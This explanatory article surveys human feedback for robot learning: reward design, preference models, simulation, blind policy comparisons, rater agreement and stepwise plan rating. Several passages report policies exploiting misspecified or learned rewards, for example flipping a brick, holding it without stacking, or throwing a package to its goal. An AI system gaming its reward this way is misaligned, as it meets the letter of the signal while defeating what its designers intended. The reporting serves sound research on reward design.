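# Human feedback for robots: rating plans and trajectories, designing rewards and training in simulation

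## Robots, rewards and why people are asked to judge

Human feedback for robots covers methods in which people judge what a robot plans or does, and engineers turn those judgements into a training signal. A judgement can be a simple yes or no after an attempt, or as detailed as marking the second when the gripper slipped. Training mostly happens in simulation, where a robot can fail many thousands of times with little harm, but what it learns then has to work on a real machine. Researchers turned to these methods because defining good behaviour exactly in code has proved hard, even for chores that anyone can judge at a glance.

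To put a cup on a saucer, a robot arm has to reach for the cup, grasp it, lift it, place it on the saucer and release it. An untrained person can watch and say whether it went well, but it is harder to write a formula that produces the same judgment.

### The policy and its loop

The policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that runs in a loop and chooses the arm's next action from what it observes. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of this loop for a pair of table-mounted arms controlled by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. At each decision, the model receives colour images from one camera overlooking the table and one on each wrist, the arms' position readings, and a message indicating whether the last command finished. In the simulated version of the set-up, it replies with a target pose for the gripper and a finger opening. A motion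 planner then computes a path and checks it for collisions, the joints follow the path, and the loop repeats with new images.

The model needs the fresh images because a finished command only means that the arm moved, and the fingers may have closed without gripping anything. These arms have no contact-force sensors, so the model has to infer from images and joint readings whether it is holding the cup.

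Astra acts here as a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text, and other software converts the answer into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a VLM and trained further to output robot actions itself. Neither kind is reliable yet. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLA policies on real arms across 30 tabletop tasks, and the best had a success rate of 42.67%. Astra, with no training on the tasks, succeeded in 45.8% of real trials on the 16 household tasks of Yu and colleagues. The two sets of tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. Astra nested one cup inside another in all three real trials, but it failed all twelve trials of the four tasks that require the robot to break contact and re-establish it midway, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Three trials are weak evidence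 about any single task, though the twelve failures together show a fairly clear pattern.

### Trajectory, reward and return

A trajectory is the record of one attempt's observations and actions in order, from the first camera frame to the open gripper at the end. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, a task similar to the cup and saucer example. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

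At every step the learner receives one number, the reward. The return is the sum of these numbers over the attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the arm earns a single reward of 1 when the cup is standing on the saucer. If that happens at step 50, the return is about 0.61, and at step 100 it is about 0.37. The quicker attempt therefore gets the higher return, whether or not anyone wanted the arm to work quickly.

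Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write as

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}^\pi$ is the average over the attempts that it would produce. The cup does not always start in the same place, so one lucky attempt says little.

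The search works by trial and error. In Popov and colleagues' method, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's actions, so that the arm tries things it would not otherwise do, and stores what happened. A second network learns from this store to predict the return that follows from a given action in a given state. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to raise the predicted return, and the arm tries again. None of this is specific to bricks or cups. Only the reward defines the task, so the policy is not trained to meet any requirement that the reward leaves out.

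### Why nobody can simply write the reward down

The obvious reward for the cup is 1 when it stands on the saucer and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this a sparse reward. An untrained arm moving at random almost never earns it, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues found that the sparse reward alone taught the arm nothing about the full stacking task when both bricks started on the table. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 0.17 for policies trained with sparse rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks.

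The usual remedy is to reward partial progress. The brick-stacking arm received 0.125 once its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for the finished stack. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm still learned nothing beyond the grasp. It learned to stack only when the researchers added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination. *Beyond Pick-and-Place (2021)* uses a longer sequence of steps that closely matches the cup-and-saucer task: grasp the object, lift it more than 10 centimetres, hover over the target, stack, and move the gripper away. An object counts as stacked if it sits within 3 centimetres of the right spot horizontally and 1 centimetre vertically. Somebody had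 to choose each of those tolerances, and they do not carry over to other objects, since a cup 3 centimetres off centre may well be standing on the rim of its saucer.

Small slips in such a ladder have large effects. Popov and colleagues report three from their own work:

- The arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the code measured the brick's height from the wrong point on its surface.
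- The arm picked up the brick and then declined to stack it, since the payment for holding stopped before the payment for stacking began.
- The rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip from which stacking was impossible.

All three have simple equivalents when a robot handles a cup. It can tip the cup up by its handle, hold it indefinitely, or grip it with a finger between the cup and the saucer.

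More careful programming would have fixed those, but Lee and colleagues focus on a deeper difficulty, which is that a single number has to encode several conflicting aims. A humanoid that must push a heavy package has to walk, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and putting too much weight on any of these disrupts the others. The hand-written rewards that came with their test tasks gave an average success rate of 0.74 on the tabletop tasks but only 0.08 on four whole-body humanoid tasks. A policy can also succeed at a task while behaving badly. One policy, trained with reward code written by a language model, got the package to its goal by throwing it. Rewarding a robot for copying a known good motion doesn't solve the problem either. *Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation (2026)* points out that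 a reward for following a recorded path can lead the robot to drive an object into the side of a box once the box has moved.

Household tasks have many aims like these. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting a table. The cutlery has to end up in the right places, but the robot should also handle fragile plates carefully, avoid pointing a knife at anyone nearby, and finish reasonably quickly. An engineer could write a reward term for each aim, but would then have to weight them by deciding, for example, how many seconds saved are worth a chipped plate. Most people could not answer that, but they can watch two attempts and say which they prefer, which is the main reason for asking them.

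### What the simulator supplies

Most of the attempts take place in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move, collide, slip and bend. The first reason is speed. NVIDIA (2025) reports that *Isaac Lab*, its simulation framework for robot learning, ran more than 1.6 million steps a second, learning included, for an arm opening a drawer, with eight graphics processors running 16,384 copies of the scene at once. The brick-stacking arm needed just under 10 million steps. These would take nearly six days of uninterrupted motion on one physical robot at 50 milliseconds a step, but about six seconds at the drawer task's rate. The simulator runs more slowly when contacts are harder or when it has to render camera images. Even so, the gap is several orders of magnitude, and *UniLab (2026)* names six systems that have made such massively parallel simulation standard practice.

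Resets matter nearly as much. After every attempt, the cup has to be put back. A simulator does this automatically, but in a laboratory a person does it, and the person affects the outcome. Yakefu and colleagues saw measured success rates swing from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same model, task and props. Testers who had built the model themselves drifted towards placing objects where it tended to succeed. A simulator can also reset to the middle of a task. Popov and colleagues started attempts at points along the path of an already competent policy, some of them with the brick nearly in place. The arm then learned the full task within a million steps, using the same sparse reward from which it had previously learned nothing.

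A simulator also holds privileged state, which is exact information, such as object positions and contact forces, that a real robot's cameras do not show. A rule like "3 centimetres above the table" takes one line of code if the program already has the brick's height, but checking it on a physical bench takes extra instruments. The policy can use privileged state as well as the reward. NVIDIA describes a common two-stage arrangement in which a teacher policy learns from the exact state, and a student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what real sensors would provide.

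Finally, no cups break. High-speed collisions and hardware faults are dangerous to stage with real equipment and cost nothing in software.

None of this determines what the reward should be. The simulator can calculate how hard a cup hits its saucer to several decimal places, but not how hard the cup would have to hit to make a guest wince.

### From a choice to a score

The two lines of work came together over about a decade. In 2017, the year of the brick-stacking work, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained policies on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. In 2021 Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, ran both simulation and learning on a single graphics processor. Since then, researchers have begun to use language models to write reward code and VLMs to replace human raters. However, in *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on recordings of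 real robots and found that none excelled across tasks.

A rater, meaning a person who judges a plan, a step or a trajectory, can give a yes or no, a score for progress, or a preference between two attempts. Preferences need some mathematics before they can train anything, because a learner needs a number and "the first one was better" is not a number. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each attempt has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring attempt A to attempt B is

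$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the arm sets the cup down in the middle of the saucer both times, quietly in attempt A and with a clatter in attempt B. A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2, a difference of 0.8. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, the model gives a probability of about 1/1.45, or 0.69, that a rater will choose A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. In training, people's choices are already known, and the algorithm adjusts the scores produced by a network, called a reward model, to make those choices as probable as possible.

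The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would also give 0.69, so the scores don't show whether either attempt was acceptable, and both might have chipped the cup. The model also puts every attempt on one scale, and Torne and colleagues object that an overall preference is ambiguous when one attempt is faster and the other safer. If half the raters care about speed and half about safety, Bradley-Terry gives the two attempts equal scores, as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Raters now have to do the weighting that the engineer could not, and their weights are harder to inspect because they are implicit in their choices.

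In the cup example, people watch attempts and judge them, and a reward model learns to predict the reward that their judgements imply. Reinforcement learning in a simulator then trains a policy to maximise that reward, using far more attempts than people will ever watch. Finally, the policy moves to a physical arm, where it handles a real cup and works from camera images instead of exact positions. If the arm sets the cup down with a clatter, the cause may be a rater who had the sound off, a reward model trained on too few clatters, a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward, or a simulated saucer that was softer than real china.

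## How raters judge a whole attempt

Trajectory-level feedback is a single judgement on a complete attempt. A rater can record success or failure, grade the attempt against a written rubric, estimate its progress from 0 to 100, choose between it and another attempt, or describe what happened. These methods take different amounts of work, and each leaves out some information about the attempt. Much of the evidence about them comes from projects that rank policies rather than train them, but reward models learn from the same kinds of judgement, so any faults in the judgements would affect those models too.

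### From pass or fail to a written reason

The quickest judgement a rater can give is whether the attempt succeeded. For *PROVE* (2026), a study of automatic judging for robots that move around and handle objects, the main annotator judged each attempt from the instruction, the opening scene and the final camera frames, and could watch the full replay if the case was unclear. A simulator can also apply this label, since it knows where every object is, but it relies on success checks that someone has to write. Annotators reviewed 8,677 attempts on which the simulator's checks and the study's automatic judge disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the simulator on only 397. These were all disputed cases, so the figure is not the checks' overall error rate, but it suggests that the checks need a human audit.

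Final frames don't show how the robot moved the cup to the saucer. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers reviewed 908 attempts that had all been labeled successes and graded them high, medium or low. A high grade meant the robot moved directly and smoothly to the object. When the task was to move one object near another, a medium grade allowed at most one collision or one drop.

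A rubric keeps some of that detail for attempts that fall short. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, score a task very like the cup and saucer, placing a mug on a coaster, with one point for each stage:

1. The robot grasps and lifts the mug.
2. It brings the mug to the coaster or above it.
3. The mug touches the coaster, but the coaster does not fully support it.
4. The coaster fully supports the mug, and the robot has let go.

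Scoring is quick once the rubric exists, but someone has to write one for every task. Lee and colleagues' *RoboReward* uses a general five-level rubric instead. Average progress can also hide differences in success rate. Two VLA policies, GR00T N1.7 and G0.5, both averaged 35% progress on the mug task over 25 attempts each, but GR00T succeeded in 12% of its attempts and G0.5 in none. The scoring of dangerous attempts is more worrying for safety. Raters may stop a robot that is about to damage itself or its surroundings, and the attempt then scores zero, the same as if the arm had never moved. A reward model trained only on these scores could not distinguish a dangerous policy from an idle one.

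A progress score from 0 to 100 needs no rubric, so it suits tasks that the rater has just invented. But the rater has to decide what "half done" means, and may not decide the same way each time. The score can also miss quality altogether. *Shades of Success* (2026) compared several automatic scores with people's 1–5 ratings of 105 attempts. A score based on learned task progress had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, while one based on the relation between the objects reached 0.81. A robot can disturb that relation without slowing down or moving any differently, and the progress score then misses the disturbance.

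A rater who chooses between two attempts doesn't need a scale. However, the robot has to make a second attempt from a matching start, which on a physical robot means putting everything back by hand, and the choice doesn't show whether either attempt was acceptable. A written reason takes the most work, but it is the only form of feedback that records why the rater decided as they did. Somebody has to convert it into numbers before ordinary reinforcement learning can use it.

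### Two anonymous policies in one scene

Because each form loses something different, a project can collect several at once. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, did this on physical robots at seven academic institutions, all using the same model of arm and gripper. One comparison goes as follows:

1. The rater requests a pair of policies. A central server picks two at random from a pool of seven and returns only network addresses, so the rater does not know which policies they are.
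2. The rater arranges a scene from whatever objects are to hand and types an instruction.
3. The rater runs policy A until it finishes or time runs out, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs policy B.
4. The rater gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the policy they prefer, and explains the choice in writing.
5. The server stores the answers with the recordings and combines all the comparisons into a ranking.

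The progress score reflects the furthest point the policy reached, so an arm that carries the cup to the saucer and then drops it can keep credit for the carrying. Raters have no rule for the preference and decide for themselves what "better" means.

Hiding the names guards against the bias that Yakefu and colleagues saw in testers who had built the model. A rater still chooses the scene, but cannot know which policy that scene favours. Laboratories use the same idea on a smaller scale. In the hardware tests for *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), an operator ran every variant of a policy from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. Changes in the light, wear on the robot and lapses in the operator's attention therefore affected all the variants about equally.

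Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they had raters run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score those too. The average progress scores from all 4,284 attempts gave an exhaustive ranking of the seven policies. Rankings from the pairwise preferences matched it better than the ranking from a conventional test, which ran each policy 44 times across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

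That result is encouraging, but the test favoured RoboArena. The exhaustive ranking came from the same scenes, tasks and raters as the comparisons, while the conventional test used its own tasks. The exhaustive ranking was also based entirely on progress scores, so a preference that reflected something other than progress could only count as an error. A plain average of the progress scores from the paired attempts also matched the exhaustive ranking well.

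Preferences and progress scores conflicted in 11% of comparisons. In some, the rater preferred one policy even though the scores were equal, and in others the rater preferred the policy with the lower score. The raters' written reasons explain several of these cases by describing differences that progress scores don't capture. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but only one did it on the first try. In another, both succeeded, but one was sluggish. In a third, both robots wrongly picked up a cup that they should have pushed and then set it down, after which one returned to its starting pose and the other kept grabbing at the cup.

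### Allowing for difficulty

The Bradley-Terry model from the previous section treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. RoboArena's raters invent their own tasks, and a task that is trivial or hopeless for both policies shows little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks, which they call buckets, and write the probability that A beats B as

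$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big]$$

Here $\theta_A$ is the general ability of policy A, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of bucket $t$, and $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons that fall into it. The offset $\psi_{A,t}$ accounts for A being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The first $\sigma$ is the probability that A solves the task, and the square bracket is the probability that B does not. The algorithm infers the buckets without labels by alternating between estimating which bucket each comparison belongs to and adjusting the other values to fit.

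Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0, with no offsets. On a task of difficulty 0.5, the formula gives A a 0.39 chance of a clear win and B a 0.14 chance. On a very hard task, with a difficulty of 5, the chances fall to about 0.018 and 0.007, because both policies nearly always fail. In both cases A is 2.7 times as likely to win as B, the same ratio as in the plain Bradley-Terry model. Difficulty by itself therefore affects how often there is a winner, but not which policy is more likely to win, which only the offsets can change.

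This version ranked the policies more accurately than plain Bradley-Terry or Elo, the rating method used in chess, but there are two reasons for caution. With the default 60 buckets and seven policies, the model fits 420 offsets to 612 comparisons, so the results must depend heavily on the penalty that keeps the offsets small. The formula also assumes that the winning policy solved the task and the other failed, so when a rater prefers the quicker of two successes, the model treats the slower one as a failure.

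### Crowd workers and simulated attempts

Comparing policies on physical robots is slow because someone has to set up and reset every scene. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves the attempts into simulation, so people only have to judge them. Its software estimates the camera's position from a video of a real robot, rebuilds the objects as three-dimensional models and fills in the background. Two policies then attempt the task from the same starting point in this simulated scene, and raters watch the recordings side by side.

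The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Jangir and colleagues do not state how many took part. The workers made 8,749 comparisons of six policies in 70 simulated scenes. To qualify, a worker had to judge at least 8 of 10 practice pairs correctly. The pairs had obvious answers, and someone choosing between the two robots at random would pass about 5% of the time. The quiz therefore screens out people who aren't paying attention, but it doesn't test whether those who pass would agree on close calls.

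Workers had to describe what each robot did before they could choose. Jangir and colleagues report that requiring a written justification made the judgements more accurate, but they do not say by how much. The effect is plausible, since workers have to watch both videos to describe them. A controlled comparison of judgements with and without the writing would show whether the gain is worth the extra time.

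The workers' comparisons put the six policies in the same order as a VLM's progress scores did. Unlike the workers, the VLM also received the positions of the objects and the robot from the simulator. Agreeing on the order of six policies is much easier than agreeing on individual attempts, and the workers' ranking was calculated without the comparisons they called ties.

The evidence is weakest on agreement with the real world. Jangir and colleagues rebuilt one task, putting a carrot on a plate, on a physical bench and ran three policies there. Two succeeded both there and in simulation, and the third failed in both because it couldn't grasp the carrot. This tests the simulator more than the raters, because it compares outcomes rather than people's preferences. They argue that recreating many scenes accurately would be very difficult and that real-world testing is what they want to replace,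 which explains why the check is small. But it doesn't show whether the full ranking would hold on physical robots. That is especially doubtful where contact matters, because the software uses a VLM to guess each object's mass and friction from an image. A worker who prefers the gentler placement of a cup is therefore partly judging that guess.

### Paid operators at 124 sites

The largest current study again used physical robots. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators to set up the scenes, run the robots and judge the results, because they considered it hard to sustain the work with volunteers and students. They tested five VLA policies and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra.

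Operators fill in a form like RoboArena's, giving a preference (which may be a tie), progress scores and written feedback. They also rate how hard the task seemed, from 1 to 10. Systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Operators record this rating along with their verdict, so it may partly reflect the failures they have just watched.

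The ranking method uses the rating as a starting guess and lets the results correct it. The probability that policy $p$ succeeds at task $t$ is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t), \qquad \beta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \tau^2)$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ the task's difficulty. The second expression means that tasks with a human rating of $k$ have difficulties scattered around a typical value $\mu_k$, which rises with $k$. If both policies succeed, the model lowers its estimate of the task's difficulty, and if both fail, it raises it.

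This main ranking uses only success or failure, not the preferences that operators record for every pair. That avoids treating a slow success as a failure, but it also ignores any difference between two successes or two failures. Pairs in which both attempts fail must be common, since no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. Progress scores separate only some of these pairs. In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA policy, the two made equal progress in 242.

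Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on where the data came from by repeatedly splitting the sites in half and ranking the systems separately in each half. On two of the robot types, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. On the SO-101, a low-cost arm, they matched on only 59% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Settling the ranking also took far more data than RoboArena's 100 comparisons would suggest. Random samples of about 1,123 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs on average. Reaching 95% took about 4,755, but that is more than four-fifths of all the data, and a sample that large is bound to resemble the whole. Choosing pairs where the ranking was still uncertain cut the number of comparisons needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500.

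### How far raters agree

The halves of a network differ in their scenes, tasks and raters, so none of these figures shows whether two people would judge the same attempt alike. Other studies measured this directly by giving the same recordings to several people. *BOT-Scale* (2026) and *Eval-Actions* (2026) collected quality scores for robot attempts. Annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026) looked for failures in clips used to evaluate robot world models, which predict how a scene will unfold.

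| Source | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROVE* | Success or failure, 1,000 attempts | 2 | Same label on 95.4% |
| *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* | High, medium or low quality, 908 successes | 2 | Kappa 0.85 |
| *RoboGaze* | Whether a clip contains a failure, 914 clips | 2 | Kappa 0.74 |
| *BOT-Scale* | Quality from 1 to 5, 800 simulated videos | 8 | Single-rater correlation 0.82 |
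| *Eval-Actions* | Quality from 1 to 10 | 10 | Single-rater ICC 0.88 |

These statistics can't be compared directly. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 95.4% is not corrected for chance. It would correspond to a kappa of about 0.91 if half the attempts had succeeded, but only about 0.74 if nine in ten had failed, because two people who nearly always answer "failure" will agree most of the time by chance. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the videos rather than from the people scoring them.

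Agreement is good on the whole, and averaging over more raters improves it. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ raters from the correlation $r_1$ of a single one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Given the single-rater reliability of 0.82 in *BOT-Scale*, the predicted reliability of the average is about 0.90 for two raters, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for eight. A ninth would add only 0.003. The measured reliability for eight was slightly lower, at about 0.95. For someone on a fixed budget, these figures suggest using two or three raters per video and spending the rest on more videos. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters, so it won't help if the camera angle hides a crack in the saucer from all of them.

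Long recordings are harder to judge. In *RoboGaze*, annotators' agreement on spotting a failure, measured by kappa, fell from 0.77 on clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 on clips longer than 80 seconds. Their agreement on how serious the failure was fell from 0.61 to 0.46 on a comparable scale. This matters for safety because a reward that penalises serious failures more heavily depends on judgements of severity, on which annotators agreed less.

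Camera angle, playback speed and the rater's expertise should also affect ratings, but the evidence is thin. None of the three large comparison projects tested this by varying them across ratings of the same attempts. From directly overhead, a mug that merely touches its coaster can look much like one that rests on it, and the rubric above gives three points for touching and four for resting. Playing a video at double speed would make it harder to notice the hesitation and sluggishness that RoboArena's raters mention in their reasons.

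The projects chose raters with different levels of expertise. RoboArena's raters included many of its own authors, while Jangir and colleagues argue that ordinary people are the right judges because robots will serve them. The ten experts in *Eval-Actions* were somewhat more consistent than the eight raters in *BOT-Scale*, but they scored different videos on a different scale, so the difference in consistency can't be attributed to expertise.

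### One verdict or several

Torne and colleagues object that overall preferences mix speed with care, and the same objection applies to single scores. In the user study in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), people gave one mark from 1 to 5 for both following the instruction and executing it well. The scores in *Eval-Actions* combine completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. A policy trained on such marks might learn that a quick attempt with a small collision is as good as a slow, clean one, even though nobody decided that it should be.

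The high agreement in *Eval-Actions* may not mean that the raters weighted the four aspects similarly. Very different weights should have produced more disagreement, but the experts were told whether each attempt had succeeded before they scored it, and this probably made their scores more similar. Even if they had agreed fully, we could not tell from that agreement what weights they used.

It is better to have raters judge each aspect separately, as Torne and colleagues propose. Separate answers also show which judgements to trust, which a single overall score would hide. Annotators for *RoboGaze* marked when a failure took place. Their time spans overlapped by 0.64 for problems with task progress, where 1 would be a perfect match, but by only 0.53 for physically implausible events.

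Each separate question takes more of the rater's time, and someone has to write the questions in advance. One RoboArena rater preferred a policy because it put an object down beside the bowl, which seemed the more natural place, and probably nobody would have thought to put that on a form. Keeping the overall preference and adding a few specific questions, including at least one about damage or danger, seems a sensible compromise. An engineer still has to decide how much a collision should count compared with slowness, but can change that decision later without asking anyone to watch the videos again.

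## How raters judge plans and single steps

Stepwise feedback rates single plan steps or moments of an attempt, so it can show where the attempt went wrong, which a single rating of the whole attempt can't. A rater can give this feedback before the robot moves, by reading a plan written in ordinary language, or during the attempt, by scoring the motion as it happens. Raters can reread a written plan, but when they score live motion, the robot's arm has often moved on to something else by the time they press a button.

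### Four questions about one step

Many robots split the work between a language model that writes a list of steps and a policy that carries out each one. A rater can ask four things about a step: whether the robot can do it now, whether it helps with the task, whether it comes in the right order, and whether it is safe. Suppose the saucer is on the table, the cup is in a closed cupboard and a guest is sitting between them. A language model returns this faulty plan for putting the cup on the saucer:

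| Step | Possible now? | Helps? | Right order? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasp the cup | No, the cupboard is shut | Yes | No, it must follow step 2 | Yes |
| 2. Open the cupboard | Yes | Yes | No, it must precede step 1 | Yes |
| 3. Turn the teaspoon round | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Yes |
| 4. Swing the cup past the guest's head to the saucer | No, the gripper is empty | Yes | Yes | No |
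| 5. Lower the cup onto the saucer | No, the gripper is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Open the gripper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Based on the answers, steps 1 and 2 should be swapped, step 3 should be removed, and step 4 needs another path. A plain "wrong" beside each line would not show which correction the planner should make.

Step 5 fails only because the grasp in step 1 failed and left the gripper empty. Raters need a rule for steps that fail because of an earlier error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with written reasoning rather than robots, uses only the position of the first error, because it can become unclear what "correct" means after that. This rule saves effort, but here it would record only step 1. The swing past the guest's head would go unmarked, and it would become a real danger once someone corrected the first two steps. It seems better to have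 raters judge each step as if the earlier ones had worked, and to ask them about safety at every step.

The questions also require different knowledge. Most people can say whether turning a teaspoon helps, but whether the robot can perform a step depends on its reach, its strength and what is in front of it. *GroundAct* (2025) had annotators check whether whole task scenarios respected weight limits, access, tool requirements and material properties. The five annotators came from graduate programmes in robotics and related fields, and each had to reach a kappa of at least 0.75 against reference labels before starting. An automatic plan checker in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) compares the plan with the image given to the planner and flags steps such as "open the drawer" when the drawer is already open. It also checks for missing enabling steps and steps in the wrong order. The rubric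 in *EmbodiedBrain* (2025) has similar criteria and adds one for repetitive or meaningless steps.

A program that compares a plan with a reference answer can easily miss the order of the steps. Suppose the reference plan is "open, grasp, carry, lower, release". The faulty plan contains all five steps, so a check that ignores order gives it 5 out of 5. A check that compares the plans position by position gives it 0 out of 5, because the swap and the teaspoon put every step in the wrong place. *RoboGPT-R1* (2025) uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order. Here that is "open, carry, lower, release", or 4 out of 5. This score reflects the planner's mistakes more fairly, but it doesn't account for the guest's head, and the plan would still leave the cup in the cupboard.

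### Valid plans and failed attempts in SayCan

An early robot system shows why a plan needs its own rating. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, which picked each step for a mobile kitchen robot from a fixed list of skills. It scored every skill by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{skill is a suitable next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

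A language model supplied the first probability, which corresponds to the question "does it help?" A network trained by reinforcement learning supplied the second, which corresponds to "is it possible now?", by predicting whether the skill would work from where the robot stood. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the cup" 0.6 and "find the cup" 0.3, but no cup is in view, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the cup. When Ahn and colleagues removed the second probability, the share of valid plans fell from 84% to 67%. On the 11 instructions that depended most on the current state of the robot and the room, it fell from 64% to 18%.

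Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and the plan passed if at least two said it could. Three raters also watched the robot attempt the task and judged whether it succeeded, using the same rule.

| Test | Valid plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| 101 instructions, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| 101 instructions, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| 21 drawer tasks | 100% | 33% |

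The rates differ because a valid plan only names the right skills, and the robot then has to perform them. Errors accumulate, so if each of five steps works 95% of the time, all five work only 77% of the time. The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen, and moving to the real one hurt execution much more than planning. On 15 plainly worded instructions, the share of valid plans was 93% in both kitchens, while the share of successful executions dropped from 87% to 47%. In the drawer tasks, the robot could not reliably chain its movements.

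These figures describe a robot from 2022, but rating plans separately from execution still matters for training. If the planner had learned only from the execution ratings on the drawer tasks, about 14 of 21 correct plans would have counted as failures. Training the arm on the plan ratings would have been equally misleading, since every plan passed.

Raters also helped select the recordings from which the robot learned its skills. They marked a recording as unsafe if the robot hit its surroundings, undesirable if it disturbed irrelevant objects, and infeasible if the skill was impossible or already done. Any of these marks removed the recording from the data for imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions. This stops the policy from copying collisions, but the policy is also never trained on examples labelled as things to avoid.

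### Labels for every step

SayCan's raters passed or failed each plan as a whole, whereas *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) labels single actions. The actions came from TEACh, a collection of recordings of people operating a simulated household robot. The operators picked up things they didn't need and switched appliances off before switching them on. Hariharan and colleagues labelled 1,408 actions by hand, marking which to remove and where one was missing, then tested how well language models could find the same errors.

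In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 80% of the errors, and 93% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but found only 68% of the errors. A baseline of hand-written rules found 22%. In a second set-up, one model criticised the plan and another revised it, for up to five rounds. With Google's Gemini 2.5 in both roles, this set-up found 89% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were right. The figures in the paper's summary, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", come from different judges. The judge that found 90% of the errors was right in only 80% of its flags. Newer models may well do better.

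In one of the false alarms, a person setting a table picks up a plate, puts it down and picks up a second plate, and the judge marked the second pick-up as redundant. The judge received a list of action names but no picture, so it could not tell that there were two plates.

The hand labels have weaknesses too. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an action is necessary involves subjective judgement and may be inconsistent. Their formal aim is also the shortest sequence that achieves the goal:

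$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} |\pi| \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ achieves the goal}$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in plan $\pi$. Under this aim, checking that the saucer isn't cracked is an unnecessary action, and so is waiting for the guest to move. Someone who wants a careful robot would have to write the care into the goal.

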